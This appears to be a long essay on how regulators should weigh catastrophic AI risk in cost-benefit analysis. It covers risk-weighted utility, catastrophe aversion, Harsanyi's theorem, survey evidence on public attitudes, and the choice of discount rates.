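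The same function gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a weight of 1 − 0.999², almost exactly twice its probability. With r(p) = p^2.5, the weight is about two and a half times the probability, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing a million life-years counts as much as a certain loss of about 2,500 life-years, compared with 1,000 under risk neutrality. This is a substantial increase, but it falls far short of requiring regulators to avoid the worst case whatever the sacrifice.

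### The case for averaging

Defenders of expected utility object that people with such weights respond to things that should make no difference. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) presents the standard example, from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets, and the player chooses between A and B, and separately between C and D.

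| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to choose B over A but C over D. A and B pay the same on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D. On the last 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Someone who looked only at the tickets where her choice makes a difference would therefore choose either A and C or B and D. Buchak's theory allows the popular choice of B and C, because B guarantees a million and neither C nor D guarantees anything. Her critics can answer that a regulator should not build this sensitivity to guarantees into public policy merely because it is common.

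Even if the critics are right, they have not yet established neutrality about welfare, because a person who maximises the expected square root of her QALYs also passes the ticket test. To go further, they can question whether anyone is purely risk-averse. On one view, calling one outcome twice as good as another means that the person would accept an even chance of the first, with nothing otherwise, in place of the second for certain. On that view, an elderly woman who prefers 45 months of life for certain to an even chance of 100 values 100 months less than twice as much as 45, even if she says she values every month equally. The time trade-off method cannot settle whether she does value them equally, because it assumes that every year counts equally.

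Thoma considers long-run arguments the strongest on the other side. Buchak accepts them for repeated gambles. One coin toss for $10 or nothing may be less attractive than a certain $4, but over 1,000 tosses the gamble pays close to $5,000 and the sure option pays $4,000, so nearly everyone should gamble. An agency that issues many rules on roads, drugs and workplaces is in a similar position. If it always chooses the more certain option, even when that option saves fewer lives on average, it will almost surely save fewer lives over the decades.

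Extinction leaves no later rounds over which outcomes could average out, so the argument does not apply to it directly. It does show that caution can mean preventing fewer expected deaths for the same money. Suppose an agency spends up to $10 million per expected death prevented on the roads and, using r(p) = p^2.5, up to $25 million per expected death prevented from AI. A dollar moved from the last AI measure to the last road measure would then prevent two and a half times as many expected deaths. Anyone who favours the higher limit for AI owes road users a fuller explanation than that people are risk-averse.

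### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Regulators often do not know how the people they protect feel about risk. Buchak proposes that when we decide for someone else, we should use her risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume that she is as risk-averse as a reasonable person can be. If we assume less risk aversion and things go badly, she can complain that we took a chance she would have refused. For example, a driver whose rear seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to set off without fixing them, but not to fix them first and arrive late.

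Buchak guesses that a reasonable person can give the worse half of the possible outcomes at most about five times the weight of the better half. The function r(p) = p^2.5 is near that limit. She excludes the rule of considering only the worst outcome, because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

Buchak's climate example compares two policies. Under the industrious policy, people emit freely and face a 5% chance of drastic warming. The precautionary policy lowers that chance to 1%, but people lose the benefits of unrestricted industry. Her numbers for how good each outcome is for each group are only illustrative.

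| Policy | Present people | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% chance of −1,000, otherwise 500 | 5% chance of −10,000, otherwise 500 |
| Precautionary | 1% chance of −1,000, otherwise 0 | 1% chance of −10,000, otherwise 0 |

A risk-neutral future person would prefer the industrious policy, which has an expected value of −25 for her, compared with −100 for the precautionary policy. If she is risk-averse, with r(p) = p^2.5, she would prefer the precautionary policy, which she would value at about −248, compared with −764 for the industrious one, a difference of 516. Present people do better under the industrious policy, by 435 if they are risk-neutral. If the two groups are equally large and their gains and losses can be added together, the risk-averse future people's gain of 516 from the precautionary policy exceeds the present people's loss of 435, so the precautionary policy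 is better overall.

Unlike a strict precautionary principle, this default still permits a risky policy if its benefits are large enough. In the example, a risk-neutral future person would accept the industrious policy if its good outcome were worth more than about 421 to her, and the very cautious one would accept it above about 1,086. But Buchak's limit concerns the two halves of the distribution and does little to constrain its extreme end. Other risk functions that respect the limit could give a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe far more weight than p^2.5 does, so a regulator cannot use the limit to decide how much to spend on very unlikely disasters.

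Buchak also admits she cannot explain why people may complain about a danger but not about a missed benefit. With seatbelts, the missed benefit is a few minutes. If a rule delays an AI system that would have cured a fatal disease, the people who die during the delay have a complaint at least as serious as an injured passenger's. An analyst who applies the default to AI has to count such deaths among the rule's bad outcomes, which may make the cautious choice less obvious.

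### Two people with different attitudes

Present citizens can tell a regulator what they prefer, but their preferences may still conflict. According to *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022), the philosopher Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that decision-makers sometimes have to choose between an act that everyone likes less and an act that is sure to turn out worse.

The same problem arises in a simple case with two people and a coin toss. Ann and Ben both value every month of life equally. Ann is risk-averse and prefers 45 certain months to an even chance of 100 or none, whereas Ben is risk-neutral and prefers the gamble. The table shows how many months each would live.

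| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann 45, Ben 100 | Ann 45, Ben 0 |
| 2 | Ann 100, Ben 47 | Ann 0, Ben 47 |

Ann prefers policy 1, which gives her 45 months for certain. Ben prefers it too, because an even chance of 100 months is worth 50 months to him and policy 2 gives him only 47. But policy 2 turns out better however the coin lands, provided it does not matter which of them gets which lifespan. Under either policy, one person gets 100 months on heads and nothing on tails, while the other gets 45 months under policy 1 and 47 under policy 2. The regulator must either defer to Ann and Ben and knowingly pick the worse result, or impose a policy that neither of them wants.

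Mogensen shows that a similar conflict can arise with two people who have the same attitude, if both make the popular choices in Allais's example. One person chooses between A and B while the other chooses between C and D, and the regulator can offer either B with C or A with D. Both people prefer B with C. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two packages pay the same sums and differ only in who receives which. Mogensen concludes that anyone who insists on following the two people's preference must care about something besides how good the outcomes are, such as respect for each person's right to decide about her own life.

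Philosophers disagree about how to solve this problem. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* proposes choosing a policy based on the complaints that people could make. Richard Pettigrew, whose reply Mogensen discusses, thinks a regulator only has to justify to people the risk function she uses. On his view, she should average their risk functions, giving more weight to those of cautious people, and apply the result to total welfare. For Ann and Ben, this always selects policy 2. Mogensen answers that every possible risk function does the same, so the regulator cannot claim to have taken their attitudes into account by choosing that policy.

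Blessenohl's conflict does not arise with extinction, because it requires people's fortunes to differ, so that Ann can be safe while Ben gambles. If everyone lives or dies together, a policy that is better in every outcome is better for each person in every outcome, so everyone has reason to prefer it. The regulator can also value each person's prospects before adding them up, or apply an average risk function to the total, with the same result. If half the population is risk-neutral, the other half has r(p) = p^2.5, and all have the same amount to lose, both methods give a 1% chance of extinction a weight of about 1.7%.

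Shared fate therefore removes both the averaging defence of risk neutrality and a serious obstacle to deferring to people's own risk attitudes. The obstacle returns if the people who bear a rule's costs are not those who would profit from AI. Disagreement would also remain, because the cautious half would think 1.7% too low and the neutral half would think it too high.

### What the public says it would accept

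In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports his team's survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human lifespans. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

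Risk aversion about one's own lifespan can hardly explain the refusal of a 1% risk. A respondent who expects to live another 40 years and would die in the catastrophe is choosing between 40 certain years and a 99% chance of 60. A risk-neutral person would value the gamble at 59.4 years, and a very cautious one with r(p) = p^2.5 would value it at about 58.5. With a function of this form, she would refuse only if the exponent were above 40. She may have refused because she was thinking of her grandchildren or the end of humanity, or because she doubted the benefits. Only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A regulator who wanted to defer to her attitude to risk would first have to separate it from these other reasons.

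Support for the ten-year delay is easier to explain. Cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves someone with 40 years left to live about 1.8 expected years. Even if she were risk-neutral, she could support the delay if she thought getting AI's benefits ten years late would be a smaller loss to her than losing those 1.8 years.

People also may not have considered these risks carefully. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This gap makes it risky to treat a quick answer about extinction as a settled attitude that policy must respect. It does not prove that voters answered carelessly, because they may reasonably give priority to problems they think politicians can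 solve.

Many surveys do not measure risk attitudes. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people who attended an event at Harvard how probable an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. Someone could be risk-neutral or unwilling to tolerate the risk, whether they think a catastrophe very likely or very unlikely. To measure risk attitudes, researchers would have to state the probability and vary what people receive in return for accepting the risk, as they do in health surveys.

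The Australian questions do have one advantage over health surveys because they ask what society should accept. Thoma is sympathetic to following such views, but maintains that, whichever preferences count, analysts who take people's values from them should also take their attitudes to risk.

When nobody knows the affected people's risk attitudes, Thoma suggests repeating the analysis under a range of reasonable ones to see whether the recommendation changes. With the functions used here, a 1% risk of catastrophe would get a weight between 1% and about 2.5%. The expert forecasts of catastrophic AI risk by 2100 that Noetel cites run from 2% to 12%, a sixfold range. The value of a rule therefore depends more on which forecast the regulator believes than on whose risk attitude she adopts, unless it is reasonable to weight the extreme tail much more heavily than p^2.5 does.

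## Does risk aversion justify extra weight on many deaths at once?

Suppose a regulator in a country of 100 million people can afford only one of two safety rules. Rule A removes a hazard that gives each person a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, independently of everyone else. Rule B removes a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster this year that would kill 10 million randomly chosen people at once.

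Suppose rules A and B each prevent 1,000 deaths on average. Without rule A, a hazard would almost certainly kill between 900 and 1,100 people. Even without rule B, the disaster it guards against would probably not happen, but if it did, it would kill far more than 1,000 people. A rule against AI catastrophe resembles B, so anyone who thinks risk aversion gives such rules extra weight should be able to explain why B is better than A.

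### What each person has at stake

Rule A lowers a woman's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Rule B prevents a disaster that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening and would give her a 1-in-10 chance of dying, so it lowers her risk by the same amount. If her VSL is $10 million, she would pay $100 for either rule, and 100 million people like her would pay $10 billion in total. Greater risk aversion about her own life may change what she would pay, but the change would be the same for both rules because her own prospects are identical. People's attitudes to their own survival therefore cannot favour B over A.

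Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares a similar pair: 1,000 people who each face an independent 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that all of them die. She notes that cost-benefit analysis values the two equally only if people care only about their chance of survival and nobody outside the group would pay to reduce the risk. But people may pay more to escape a danger they cannot influence than one that depends partly on their own driving. This could favour B, but it would equally favour a rule against polluted air that kills people one at a time, because it is an aversion to lacking control. Linnerooth-Buyer separates this from an aversion to large numbers of deaths.

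People's concern for their families can also count against rule B. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, recall an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person has a 1-in-4 chance of boarding it whether they travel together or apart, but if they die together, none of them is left to grieve. Suppose everyone in the regulator's country has four close relatives. Rule A would then prevent about 4,000 bereavements on average, and rule B only 3,600, because a tenth of the victims' relatives would die in the same disaster. But losing several relatives at once may be much worse than the same losses spread across different families.

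### Counting each further death for more

A regulator could instead prefer B because of her own attitude to the total number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring the less spread-out distribution of deaths when the expected number is the same. A regulator can express this preference by measuring harm as the number of deaths raised to a power. A power of 1 is neutral, and a higher power makes each additional death count for more than the one before.

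If harm is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the 1,000 or so deaths that rule A prevents amount to a harm of 1,000^1.2, or about 3,980. The disaster's harm is 10,000,000^1.2, or about 251 million, and multiplying by its probability of 1 in 10,000 gives about 25,100. Rule B is therefore worth about 6.3 times as much as rule A. A person who dies in the disaster counts for 6.3 times as much as one who dies alone. Linnerooth-Buyer reports that many people find this unequal weighting morally repugnant.

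The figure of 6.3 also depends on which deaths the regulator adds together, and the idea of catastrophe aversion does not determine that choice. If she applies the power to each event separately, rule A prevents 1,000 events with a harm of 1 each, and B is worth 25 times as much as A. If she includes a million people who will die of other causes this year, both rules prevent additions to an already large total, and B is worth only about 1.4 times as much as A.

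She could avoid the choice by applying a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to the population's total wellbeing. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2012) show in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* that this makes her catastrophe-averse if everyone has the same wealth. But the effect can be small. If survivors have a wellbeing of 1 and the dead have 0, taking the square root of the total makes B worth only 1.03 times as much as A, because the disaster leaves nine-tenths of the population alive and the square root curves very little over that range.

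### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that rules out such an attitude. It assumes that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the regulator does too. It also assumes that if everyone finds two policies equally good, so does she, and if everyone prefers one, she prefers it. She must then judge outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with equal weights if she treats everyone alike.

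An example from Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, helps to show why. Take N identical people, and compare a 1-in-N chance that all of them die with the certain death of one person picked at random. Everyone faces a 1-in-N risk either way, so everyone is indifferent and the regulator must be too. Let h(n) be the harm she assigns to n deaths, with h(0) = 0. Her indifference means that

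(1/N) × h(N) = h(1), or h(N) = N × h(1).

The harm of ten deaths must therefore be ten times the harm of one, and the harm of 10 million deaths must be 10 million times as great. If harm is modeled as the number of deaths raised to a power, that power must be 1. In the case of A and B, respect for unanimity alone implies that the regulator has no reason to prefer either rule, because nobody has a personal reason to prefer one.

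A catastrophe-averse regulator may even override a unanimous preference. Suppose the only available version of rule B is a weaker one that removes a fifth of the danger and saves 200 lives on average. With a power of 1.2, she would still value it at about 1.26 times rule A. But rule A would cut every person's risk five times as much, so all 100 million people would prefer A.

She could reply that unanimity should count for less when it depends on ignorance. Without rule A, about 1,000 people will die, and they would not be indifferent if they knew they were the ones who would die. Some critics of Harsanyi make a similar argument, and the conflict between Ann's and Ben's attitudes to risk has already shown that following everyone's preferences can lead to a worse outcome. However, this reply gives no reason to prefer B and, if anything, draws attention to the people whom rule A is almost certain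 to save. Dropping the unanimity condition permits catastrophe aversion, but the regulator still needs an argument for it.

The theorem does allow extra weight on B if people themselves want it. If they would be distressed by mass death among strangers, or care whether their country survives, they would no longer be indifferent between A and B. That concern is part of their utility, so the regulator should count it.

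### Equality favours the other rule

Concern for equality might seem a natural ally of concern about disasters. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that the two conflict. Suppose one person has a 20% risk of death and another has none. A regulator who likes equal risks would rather give each of them an independent risk of 10%. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from 0 to 1%, while the chance that exactly one dies falls from 20% to 18%. If she judges policies only by the number of deaths, she can prefer the equal risks only if

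0.01 × h(2) + 0.18 × h(1) < 0.20 × h(1),

which means that h(2) is less than twice h(1). The second death must add less harm than the first. If she applies this reasoning to larger groups, each further death counts for less, and she must rank A above B. With a power of 0.8, for instance, B is worth only about 0.16 times as much as A.

Keeney's result assumes that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, consider this a serious limitation, because real catastrophes kill people through a common cause. Suppose a disaster would kill 10 million people whatever the regulator did, but she could choose whether it struck one region or people throughout the country. Equality and catastrophe avoidance would not conflict in this case, because spreading the danger would replace a 1-in-10,000 risk for people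 in that region with a 1-in-100,000 risk for everyone and leave the possible death toll the same.

Linnerooth-Buyer also objects that Keeney's regulator considers only the number of deaths. Someone who dislikes having one event decide everyone's fate can want everyone to face equal risk and still fear a shared disaster more than separate accidents. These preferences are consistent, but expected utility over numbers of deaths can't represent them.

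Keeney was concerned with equal risks before anyone dies. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) distinguish this from equality in what finally happens to people. The prioritarian functions in Adler and colleagues' analysis divide along similar lines, but both rate A and B equally. An ex ante prioritarian is indifferent because the two rules improve each person's expected wellbeing equally. An ex post prioritarian gives extra weight to those who die, but each person's weight is the same whether they die alone or with 10 million others. Adler and colleagues explain that both functions add up a separate score for each person, which does not depend on what happens to anyone else. Standard cost-benefit analysis and the utilitarian sum work the same way.

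In 2010, the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a function that does depend on how people's fates are correlated. For each outcome, the regulator finds the equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. She then takes the expected value of these levels. If survivors have a wellbeing of 1, the dead have 0, and she uses a square root to give priority to the badly off, then the equivalent is (1 − f)² when a fraction f of the population dies. Without rule A, a very small fraction of people is certain to die, which lowers the equivalent by about 0.00002. The disaster would lower it from 1 to 0.81, but has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is 0.000019. The first loss is slightly larger, so she slightly prefers A.

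Under this function, shared deaths are less bad because they leave less inequality between the living and the dead, and none if everyone dies. The table shows how much each method values two other rules if rule A is worth 1. One is rule B, and the other removes a 1-in-100,000 chance that all 100 million people die. All three rules save 1,000 lives in expectation.

| Method | 10 million die together (B) | All 100 million die together |
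|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, the utilitarian sum and both prioritarian sums | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's equivalent, with a square root | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Square root of total wellbeing | 1.03 | 2 |
| Deaths to the power 1.2 | 6.3 | 10 |

These figures leave out later generations. Under Fleurbaey's function, preventing the deaths of everyone alive is worth half as much as preventing the same expected number of separate deaths. Many readers will see this as a reason to reject the function, but those who care strongly about inequality in outcomes would then have to explain why the inequality between 1,000 victims and everyone else should not matter.

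### Does the public fear large accidents more?

A regulator who defers to the public might justify giving extra weight to many deaths at once by saying that people want it. In a 1995 study that Rheinberger and Treich review, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate ones were. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

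Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from hypothetical choices about lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option whose death toll varies more. Three show catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one 1984 study of several hundred students, more than 70% would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than of accidents that kill 300.

Whether people appear risk averse about deaths can depend on how the question is worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, and the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the researchers described the results as deaths, 78% of participants chose the gamble, but when they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. James Druckman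 later gave people both descriptions together, and 43% chose the certain programme.

Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance reflects a preference for fairness. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders facing a fatal disease, with a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one person chose equal doses, which makes the number of deaths only slightly more variable. The expected number is ten either way, and the standard deviation is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 when only the northerners are treated, so the respondents can hardly have been seeking a greater chance of mass death. Their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

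Evidence for catastrophe aversion has similar problems. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and an independent risk for everyone in it. When the group had 100 people, 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death over a 1-in-100 risk for each person. The independent gamble carries about a 26% chance of two or more deaths, but a negligible chance that all 100 die. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble. A French study found strong catastrophe aversion, but it involved only 22 senior officials responsible for local safety, who may have been thinking of their duties.

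Attitudes to many deaths at once also depend on the type of hazard. In a 2006 study of electricity generation, Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues found that people focused on how many a nuclear accident could kill and paid little attention to its probability. This supports catastrophe aversion, but it may also reflect people's dread of nuclear accidents and their lack of control over them. Rheinberger studied road accidents and estimated a power of 0.84, which indicates mild catastrophe acceptance. In follow-up questions, his respondents said that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, but they saw rare large ones as random events. This view concerns blame and would not carry over to a disaster that a regulator knew about and could have prevented.

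Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 potential deaths, so they are weak evidence about how people would judge 10 million. One study in the review, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, covers between 2,000 and 200 million deaths, and its results also point to acceptance. But people may feel that 1,000 deaths are less than ten times as bad as 100 because they cannot take in the larger number, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If so, their answers reflect a limit of imagination that they might want a regulator to correct. The experiments do not show public support for a power of 1.2, but they do not give her a good reason to use a power below 1 either.

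### When a disaster does more harm than its deaths

The US President and Vice President do not travel together. Flying separately makes it more likely that at least one of them dies in a crash, but much less likely that both do. Rheinberger and Treich use this policy to illustrate catastrophe aversion, but its purpose is to avoid losing both the country's leader and the leader's replacement. A regulator who is risk-neutral about total harm could approve of it, because the two deaths together would cause more than twice the damage of one.

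Sunstein makes a similar point by comparing a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he argues that losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Hospitals, courts and food supplies might fail, causing more deaths, and the survivors might not be able to rebuild.

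This is the strongest reason to prefer B to A, and it requires no risk aversion. The analyst adds the further harm to the disaster's other consequences and multiplies the total by the disaster's probability. Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out this preference, because people's prospects are no longer equal under the two rules. Anyone who survived the disaster would live in a ruined country, so each person's prospects are now better under rule B.

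The extra weight then depends on what would happen after the disaster. To make B worth 6.3 times as much as A, the disaster would have to cause further harm equivalent to another 53 million deaths, in a country with 90 million survivors. That might be plausible if the disaster destroyed the power grid and the harvest, but much less so if both were intact and other countries could send help. Each additional million deaths, or an equivalent loss, raises the ratio of B's value to A's by 0.1. Experts on food, medicine and infrastructure can debate such estimates, but they have no comparable way to judge whether 1.2 is the right power.

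An analyst who estimates these effects should not also raise deaths to a power to represent them, because she would count the same harm twice. Using a higher VSL can cause the same double counting. In his 2004 book on catastrophes, the American judge Richard Posner valued each life lost in a human extinction at $28 million. A decade later, the US Environmental Protection Agency was using about $8 million per life. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Posner chose the high figure to reflect the horror of extinction. A reader cannot tell how much of the figure represents fear beforehand, which people would feel even if the disaster never came, and how much represents a judgement that the deaths themselves are worse.

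The usual incentives to prevent accidents are also weaker for large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich note that a company may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a large accident, and that the courts might not be working after the worst ones. At $10 million per death, the liability for rule B's disaster would be $100 trillion. A company that could pay only a small part of that has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster, whereas it might be able to pay for many of the separate deaths in A. This is a reason to regulate the disaster in advance instead of relying on lawsuits, even if each death counts the same.

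## How should later benefits be discounted, and is risk aversion already in the rate?

Rules A and B both save lives this year, but an AI rule may impose its costs now and prevent a disaster decades later. The analyst then also has to decide how much a later benefit counts today, which governments usually do with a yearly discount rate. A benefit 50 years away keeps about 37% of its value at a rate of 2%, 18% at 3.5% and 3% at 7%. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% therefore cuts the benefit's present value by a factor of 11, which would more than cancel the tenfold weight that a power of 1.2 gave to the death of everyone alive. If the disaster is only ten years away, the benefit keeps 82%, 71% and 51% of its value at the same three rates, so the choice of rate matters much less to someone who expects the danger soon.

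### The Ramsey formula

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists have since turned his method into a formula for the discount rate. A planner adds up wellbeing over time, and she may mark it down by δ a year merely because it comes later. If people consume c, one more pound adds c^(−η) to their wellbeing. Compared with a pound today, a pound in t years is therefore worth

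e^(−δt) × (cₜ / c₀)^(−η).

If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then cₜ / c₀ equals e^(gt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). The value of a later pound thus falls each year by

ρ = δ + ηg.

The discount rate is the penalty for lateness (δ) plus the growth rate of consumption (g) multiplied by how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer (η). At δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2%, the rate is 2.5%. People 50 years from now would be 2.7 times as rich, so an extra pound would benefit them only 37% as much as it would benefit people today. The penalty for lateness reduces this to 29%. If people were getting poorer, g would be negative, and a future pound could count for more than a pound today.

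### Three attitudes in one number

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, recommend η = 1.25. At that value, an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone who consumes £20,000 a year as to someone who consumes £40,000. If these are two neighbours, the ratio reflects aversion to inequality between people. If they are a woman today and her granddaughter, it reflects aversion to inequality over time. If one woman has an even chance of consuming each amount, it reflects aversion to risk. She would accept a guaranteed £27,900 in place of the gamble, although the gamble's average is £30,000.

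The Green Book had used 1 for inequality over time and 1.3 for inequality between people. Freeman and Groom prefer one value for both because it is simpler and the two ideas are similar. They consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible.

Because η governs both risk aversion and discounting over time, a regulator who raises it to express a fear of risk also becomes less willing to give anything up for later people, if they will be richer. With δ = 0.5% and g = 2%, raising η from 1 to 3 lifts the discount rate from 2.5% to 6.5%, which cuts the present value of a benefit 50 years away from 29% to 4% of its future value. Jones's planner refused most of the AI gamble at η = 3, but the same η would make her nearly indifferent to the incomes of people two generations away.

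In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a way to separate the two attitudes. Their planner works backwards, one year at a time. She first replaces the uncertain future from next year onwards with a certain level of welfare, m, that she considers equally good:

m = (E[Uₜ₊₁^(1−θ)])^(1/(1−θ)).

Here E is the average over possible futures, and θ measures her aversion to risk. She then combines m with this year's consumption:

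Uₜ = [(1 − β) × cₜ^(1−η) + β × m^(1−η)]^(1/(1−η)).

In this second step, η measures only aversion to inequality over time, and β, a number slightly below 1, represents pure time preference. If θ = η, she ranks gambles as Ramsey's planner would. Some models of the stock market use θ = 10 and an η of about two-thirds. At 2% growth, ηg is then about 1.3%, but it would be 20% if η were also 10.

Separating θ from η has two drawbacks. A planner with θ above η would give up some consumption to learn the outcome sooner, even if she could not act on it, which seems an odd use of public money. And when θ is above 1, any chance of a future with zero welfare makes m zero. An analyst who wants to include extinction must therefore assign it a positive level of welfare, and her results can depend heavily on the level she chooses.

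### What happens to the rate when growth may fail?

So far growth has been certain. If it varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, the discount rate for a benefit of known size becomes approximately

ρ = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ².

Economists call the last part the precautionary term. A fall in consumption raises the value of an extra pound by more than an equal rise lowers it, so uncertainty makes a later pound worth more on average. For ordinary booms and recessions, the term is tiny, lowering the discount rate by about 0.06 percentage points when η = 1.25 and σ = 2%.

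Rare disasters matter more. Suppose each year carries a 1% chance that people lose 30% of their consumption. After such a loss, another pound would be worth about 1.56 times as much to them, and the possibility lowers the rate by about 0.56 points compared with steady growth. Freeman and Groom recommend subtracting 0.5 points for disasters of this kind. With their other values the risk-free rate is

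0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They round it up to 2% after comparing it with yields on government bonds, the guidance of other countries and a survey they ran.

The benefits of most public projects are uncertain. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers when the economy is doing well, which is when people need the extra benefit least. Analysts allow for this by adding a risk premium to the discount rate, and Freeman and Groom recommend 1 percentage point. For projects that help mainly when society is in severe decline, such as pandemic preparedness, counter-terrorism and protection in wartime, they recommend subtracting 0.5 percentage points instead, which gives a rate of 1.5%. Households buy fire insurance for the same reason. They expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, but the payout comes when they need it most.

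A rule against an AI disaster could resemble insurance in this way if the disaster would leave the survivors much poorer. If it halved their consumption, then with η = 1.25 and no pure risk aversion, a stockpile that gave them a little more food would be worth 2.4 times its ordinary price. A rule that prevented the whole collapse would be worth about 1.5 times the consumption it saved, because extra consumption matters less as people have more of it.

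Lowering the discount rate is a poor way to account for these multiples. Moving from 3% to 1.5% raises the value of a benefit ten years away by only 16%, but if consumption halves, a benefit is worth 2.4 times as much no matter when the fall happens. Freeman and Groom note that an analyst can adjust the expected benefit for risk instead of adjusting the rate. Adjusting the benefit is more accurate if the danger might arrive within a decade.

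Even then, the adjustment accounts only for people becoming poorer. Rheinberger and Treich observe that economists who model climate catastrophes usually treat them as a loss of consumption to one representative person. If a pandemic killed half the population and the survivors kept their incomes, consumption per person would not fall, so neither the precautionary term nor the insurance adjustment would reflect the deaths. The analyst has to count those separately.

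The insurance argument does not apply to extinction. Insurance is valuable because the payout helps people who have become poor, and extinction leaves nobody to help. A rule that prevents extinction benefits people in futures where humanity survives, and some of those futures may be very rich. If richer people put a higher money value on their lives, the rule's benefit grows with consumption, as a railway's does. By the logic of risk premiums, the analyst should then discount that money value faster than the value of a food stockpile. The case for the rule therefore has to rest on the lives it saves. Writing about the environment, Freeman and Groom suggest that real-options methods, which put a value on keeping choices open, handle irreversible losses such as extinction better than discounting does.

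### If AI makes later people much richer

Jones imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. With δ = 0.5% and η = 1.25, the discount rate would be 13%. People 50 years from now would be 117 times as rich as people today, and an extra pound for them would be worth about a fifth of a penny now, so there would be almost no reason to make sacrifices for their comfort.

Economic growth lowers the marginal value of money by ηg a year. Because that value is the denominator of the VSL, the VSL rises by at least as much. If an analyst includes this rise and discounts at δ + ηg, the net discount rate on future lives is at most δ. A death 50 years from now then has at least 78% of the weight of a death today, however fast the economy grows. If she instead holds the VSL at $10 million and uses the 13% rate, the later death has only 0.2% of that weight.

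Nobody knows whether AI will produce such growth. If growth is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the discount rate is equally likely to be 13% or 1.75%. The analyst should average the present values under the two rates, not the rates themselves. A benefit of known size 50 years away keeps 0.2% of its value at 13% and 42% at 1.75%. The average is 21%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 3.2%, compared with about 7.4% from averaging the rates. At longer horizons the fast-growth case contributes almost nothing to the average, and the equivalent constant rate moves towards 1.75%.

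Governments use declining rates for the same reason. Freeman and Groom tested the idea on British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations barely lower the long-run rate. Only uncertainty about whether the economy will settle into a different pattern of growth lowers it appreciably, and by less than the existing schedule implied. They recommend 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Beyond that, they recommend comparing welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound into very large errors in the value of later benefits.

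If the owners of AI companies took most of the gains, mean consumption could grow by 10% a year while the typical person's consumption barely grew. A 13% discount rate would then undervalue benefits to the typical person. Freeman and Groom raise the question of whether to use mean or median consumption when they discuss how to weight rich and poor.

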